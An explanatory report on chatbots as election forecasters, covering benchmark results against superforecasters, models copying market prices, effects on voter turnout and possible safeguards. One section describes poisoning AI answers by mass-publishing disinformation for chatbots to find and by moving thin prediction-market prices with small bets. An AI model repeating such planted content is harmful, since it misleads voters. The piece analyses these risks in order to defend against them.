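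About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew figures cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). One Pew survey found that 8% of adults use AI for election information, while a survey from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center found that 40% do. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) cites both surveys and attributes the gap to how the questions were asked. With about 270 million adults in the country, the estimates amount to about 20 million people and more than 100 million. Another Pew survey found that 65% of Americans see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. None of these surveys measured how many people had seen a probability.

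### AI systems against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main test of AI forecasting. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in the forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made famous. Every two weeks the institute sets 500 yes-or-no questions, half from data series such as inflation rates and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

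ForecastBench reports accuracy on an index that Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who gives every event a 50% chance scores 50. His examples fit the formula

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

When Harford wrote, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and AI models with no special tuning a little over 61. A forecaster could get 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't, so even the best forecasters are closer to guessing than to certainty.

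In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to combine them. On questions taken from markets and forecasting sites, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also lists the weaknesses of the comparison. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so they answered different questions from today's AI systems, and the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

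Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Its *Not So Fast* argues that discussion and updating are essential to the superforecasters' method, and cites experiments in which teams beat individuals.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid the problem of an old baseline, because its ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and the AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus also hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It combines the ten best bots into one team and the Pros into another. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

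100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

If the Pros gave 80% to an event that happened and the bots gave it 72%, the bots would score about −10.5. For each season, the table shows the probability the bots would have had to give such an event to get their average score.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability where the Pros gave 80% |
|---|---|---|
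| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the summer gap between the Pros and the bots is far too small to show that the Pros were better. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so either side could have a modest advantage. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot, so the best individual forecasters were still human. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that the Pros led "by a large margin". They did in the first half of 2025, but not in either season of 2026.

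Results from an open competition support the same conclusion. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had thought a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best humans.

Most voters don't use these specialised systems. In the spring tournament, Metaculus also entered 65 bots built on general-purpose models, all with the same standard prompt. None finished in the top ten, and only one made the top 20. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems and expects them to match top humans by the end of the year. Even then, a quick reply from a free chatbot may be less accurate than one the same model gives after a long search.

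### A forecast or a copied price

An AI system can score well by repeating the market price. ForecastBench gives models on its main leaderboard a market price for each question that has one. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that several models simply copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The prices were typically ten days old, so a model that looked up the latest ones would have done better.

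A second leaderboard withholds the prices, so models have to work out their own probabilities. Bastani and colleagues found that models were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year on these questions, compared with 0.015 on questions where they could see the price. Models have some forecasting ability of their own, but it is hard for them to improve on a price they are shown.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the market price they were given, and none reliably beat it after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) found over 25 rounds that newer models added no more information beyond a busy market's price than older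 ones did. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added at least ten times as much.

The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions with those of markets and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market, and its written explanations show that this was because it drew on market forecasts. It relied heavily on market-based trackers for one meeting and started from futures prices and Polymarket for another. A week before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market in the low 90s and the AI slightly below 90%. The cut favours a 100% forecast over a 90% one by only 10 to 9, so it is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement.

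A voter who sees a candidate at 70% on CNN and then gets 70% from a chatbot may therefore be seeing Kalshi's price twice.

### How people respond to AI forecasts

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested whether a chatbot improves people's forecasts. They gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a chatbot to consult. They instructed one group's chatbot to reason like a superforecaster, and another group's to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before. A control group used an older model that gave no numerical forecasts.

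Both forecasting chatbots made people about a quarter more accurate than the control group. Without one question that had an unusually large influence on the results, the gain was about 40% with the good chatbot and just under 30% with the deliberately bad one. The bad chatbot may have helped because even poor advice made people consider facts they would have missed. But people who benefit from a chatbot overall may not notice that its probabilities are too extreme.

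The researchers found no consistent evidence that the chatbots made people's forecasts more alike, which would have weakened the crowd's collective estimate. But the participants were working through forecasting questions and could argue with the chatbot. People who glance at a number above their search results might copy it more closely.

Older research suggests that people trust a computer's forecasts at first but lose that trust easily. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. But in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a human. An AI forecaster with a good record could therefore lose much of its audience after one famous upset.

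Chatbots can also shift people's preferences between candidates they already know well, at least when instructed to. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Because the chatbots made arguments about the candidates, the study can't show what effect a probability alone would have.

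None of these experiments measured whether an AI's win probability made anyone more or less likely to vote.

### How a chatbot differs from a market

A widely used model can give the same mistaken forecast to millions of people. In 2016 readers could see that forecasters disagreed, because their estimates of Clinton's chances ranged from 71% to 99%. If most voters asked one chatbot that assumed too little polling error, they would all get an overconfident forecast like the 99% one. This is an inference from how few companies make the popular chatbots, and no election has tested it yet.

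Asking several chatbots may not help, because they rely on much the same information. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots two weeks before the election to consult polls, betting markets and his own model. All ten predicted that the Democrats would win the House and the Senate, which they did. When he took those sources away, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate. This was one writer's informal test, but it suggests that the agreement came from the sources rather than from ten separate judgements.

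The Metaculus tournaments offer more systematic, if indirect, evidence. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. If the bots' errors had been largely independent, adding more bots should have cancelled out more of the error. Shared mistakes can't be the whole explanation, though, because the larger teams also included weaker bots.

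AI systems can also share mistakes with people. In the summer of 2026, the top AI and human forecasters both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, according to Alexander, and AI then solved one. A voter who checks an AI forecast against an expert's may therefore get the same error from both.

Unlike a market, which shows everyone the same price, a chatbot can give different people different answers. In the last four days before the midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two other AI models rated each answer's slant on a seven-point scale, with no information about which setting had produced it. With memory on, answers leaned slightly more towards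 the user's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference between answers grew by about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

The effect is small, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary. They rated the slant of whole answers and did not study probabilities. But if a similar lean affected win probabilities, each party's supporters would see slightly better odds for their own candidate, and the losing side would be more surprised by the result.

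Answers could also change with the wording of a question. Suppose a chatbot gives one candidate a 55% chance when asked whether she will win, and the same chance when asked whether she will lose. On a market, a trader could profit from a similar inconsistency. If contracts on both candidates in a two-way race cost 45 cents each, buying one of each for 90 cents would guarantee a $1 payout. Nobody earns money by correcting a chatbot's answer. Metaculus offered its outside bot makers $50,000 in prizes for accuracy in the spring, which rewards better systems in the long run but doesn't correct an answer that voters are reading today.

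Chatbots have one clear advantage over a television ticker because users can ask for reasons. Someone who thinks a 75% chance means a landslide could ask what share of the vote the candidate is likely to get. The explanations can also show where a number came from, as they did in the Financial Times test. But the model generates the explanation too, and it may not describe how the model arrived at the number.

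Chatbots may also be learning from and quoting odds that other AI systems helped to set. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that founders of forecasting companies say their systems trade profitably on Kalshi and Polymarket. Such trading could improve the forecasts, since a bot that profits by correcting a wrong price makes the odds everyone sees more accurate. But if the trading bots also treat the price as their best evidence, none of them has a reason to correct it. It is unclear how many traders on either exchange are bots of this kind, so the size of the problem is unknown.

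### Planting content for AI to find

People who want to influence an AI's answers can publish material for it to find. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false stories from a pro-Russian network called Pravda about a third of the time. The network had published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more for search engines and AI models than for human readers. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots later in 2025 and found that only 5% of replies repeated disinformation and 8% cited the network.

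The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about specific false stories, and Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots used Pravda mainly on subjects that better outlets hadn't covered. That would make a little-known local race an easier target than a presidential election, because a fake poll may be the only recent poll of the local race rather than one among hundreds.

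Distorting the odds a chatbot quotes from a prediction market could be even simpler than planting an article, since a $100 bet could move the price in many thinly traded midterm markets. Anyone who asked a chatbot for the odds soon after such a bet could have received the distorted figure without seeing how little money was in the market, a warning sign that a visitor to the exchange might notice. There is no confirmed case of someone manipulating a price to change a chatbot's answer.

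Election officials are poorly placed to deal with planted content on their own. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Isabel Linzer and Lia Merivaki, who studied "algorithmic poisoning" in the midterms, found that officials need more money, more expertise and better coordination with AI companies.

### How many votes could be at stake

Even a small effect can involve many votes when the audience is large. Suppose 10 million people would vote if nobody saw a forecast, with 5.2 million for the leader and 4.8 million for the opponent, a lead of 400,000. If a forecast makes the leader's supporters complacent and their turnout falls by one percentage point more than the other side's, the leader loses 52,000 votes. The lead shrinks to 348,000, and the leader still wins.

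The same fall could change the winner in a closer race.

| Split without a forecast | Leader's margin | Margin after a one-point larger fall | Extra fall needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% to 48% | 400,000 | 348,000 | 7.7 points |
| 50.5% to 49.5% | 100,000 | 49,500 | 2.0 points |
| 50.2% to 49.8% | 40,000 | Loses by 10,200 | 0.8 points |

If forecasts don't affect turnout, all three margins stay the same, and they barely change if both sides lose the same proportion of voters. If turnout falls by one point on each side of the first race, the leader loses 52,000 votes and the opponent loses 48,000, so the margin shrinks by only 4,000. Most of the evidence on turnout concerns falls that could affect both sides, so the one-point difference in the table is assumed rather than estimated.

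The effect of a forecast also depends on how many people see it. Suppose a forecast causes 3% of the leader's supporters who see it not to vote and has no effect on the opponent's supporters. If 8% of the leader's supporters see it, the leader loses about 12,500 votes, compared with about 62,400 if 40% see it. Those percentages are the low and high estimates of how many Americans have used AI for election information, so uncertainty about the size of the audience alone changes the estimated loss fivefold.

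An accurate forecast should do the least harm in the races where a few votes matter most. With a standard deviation of 3 points, a candidate expected to get 50.2% of the vote has only a 53% chance of winning. In the laboratory voting game, turnout fell by 0.17 points for each point of win probability away from 50%, which is a drop of about half a point at 53%. Even if everyone saw the forecast and only the leader's supporters responded, the leader in the closest race would lose about 25,000 votes, fewer than the 40,000 needed for a tie.

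Overconfident forecasts are most worrying in close races. If a chatbot gave the leader in the closest race a 90% chance, the same calculation would produce a fall of 6.8 points, far more than enough to change the winner if only one side responded. A model that underestimates polling error is likely to do so in every state, so its forecasts could be overconfident in several close races on the same night.

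### Benefits

Prediction markets cover few questions, and many of them attract little money. An AI system can estimate the chance of almost anything, including whether a town will approve a bond issue or a small bank will cut its dividend. A comparable forecast from a team of superforecasters could cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to Alexander. People planning for events that no market covers therefore have the most to gain from AI forecasts, although nobody can check those forecasts against a market price.

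AI systems can also make conditional forecasts, such as how many people will fall ill if a city closes its schools and how many if it doesn't. Prediction markets rarely offer them, partly because an exchange has to refund every trader if the condition isn't met. But Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November, the institute's experts thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at this.

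Cause and effect are harder still to judge. An economy that does badly after a party wins an election may already have been in trouble, and that trouble may be why the party won. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to study how well AI can tell cause from effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to measure the decision's true effect, which they can then compare with the forecasts.

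Harford points out that people may lose something by leaving forecasting to a computer. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, perhaps because good forecasting requires an open mind. Reading a chatbot's number is unlikely to have the same effect.

### Safeguards

Chatbots could give a range of likely vote shares alongside a win probability. Researchers have tested ranges only on forecasting websites, with mixed results. No one has tested whether a chatbot that offered both and answered questions about them would reduce misreading.

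A reply could also include the source of its number. For a market price, a useful citation would give the exchange, the time and the amount of money in the market, so that users could tell a busy market from one with a few hundred dollars in it. For the model's own estimate, it would list the polls and other sources used and show whether they included market odds. Prem and Kshirsagar's test shows a drawback of linking to the source of the odds, which is that the link also leads to a place to bet. They suggest that lawmakers encourage chatbot companies to add stronger safeguards. A company could avoid sending users to a betting page by quoting the price without a link.

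Public scoring is the safeguard with the longest record. ForecastBench and Metaculus already score hundreds of systems on events that haven't happened yet, which prevents a model from looking up the answer. But they score submitted forecasts, not what a chatbot tells an ordinary user. To check what users are told, researchers would need to ask the public versions of popular chatbots the same questions every day and keep the answers. Abazorius (2026), in *Q&A*, describes a similar project for the midterms, a public dashboard of chatbots' replies to election questions built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers could fairly easily add win probabilities and score them after the election. A company that wanted a good score would still have the forecaster's usual incentive to steer the outcome, though it would have little power to do so in most elections.

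Companies could make answers more consistent by switching off memory for election questions. The Algorithms+Elections Project's audit partly tested this, and its participants got less slanted answers with memory off. Even then, two answers to the same user differed somewhat, so companies that want everyone to see the same probability would have to store one forecast and update it on a schedule. That would make the number easier to check and criticise, but any mistake would reach everyone.

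The most restrictive option is to stop chatbots from giving odds shortly before an election. According to *Inside the Markets Aggregating Political Reality*, many countries already limit election news around polling day and will probably apply those rules to prediction markets. The essay opposes such a rule for the United States, partly because it could keep voters from learning that a race is close. Its author earns consulting income from a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi, but the Swiss and Peruvian evidence gives the argument some support.

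A limit that applied only after some results were known would be easier to justify, because early results seem to have kept many late voters at home in France's overseas territories. A chatbot could decline to estimate a race's outcome until the last polling place in that race had closed, while still answering questions about where and how to vote. No published trial has tested such a rule. The rule would also have to cover live search results, since a chatbot that withholds its own forecast could still repeat a market price that had moved in response to leaked exit polls.
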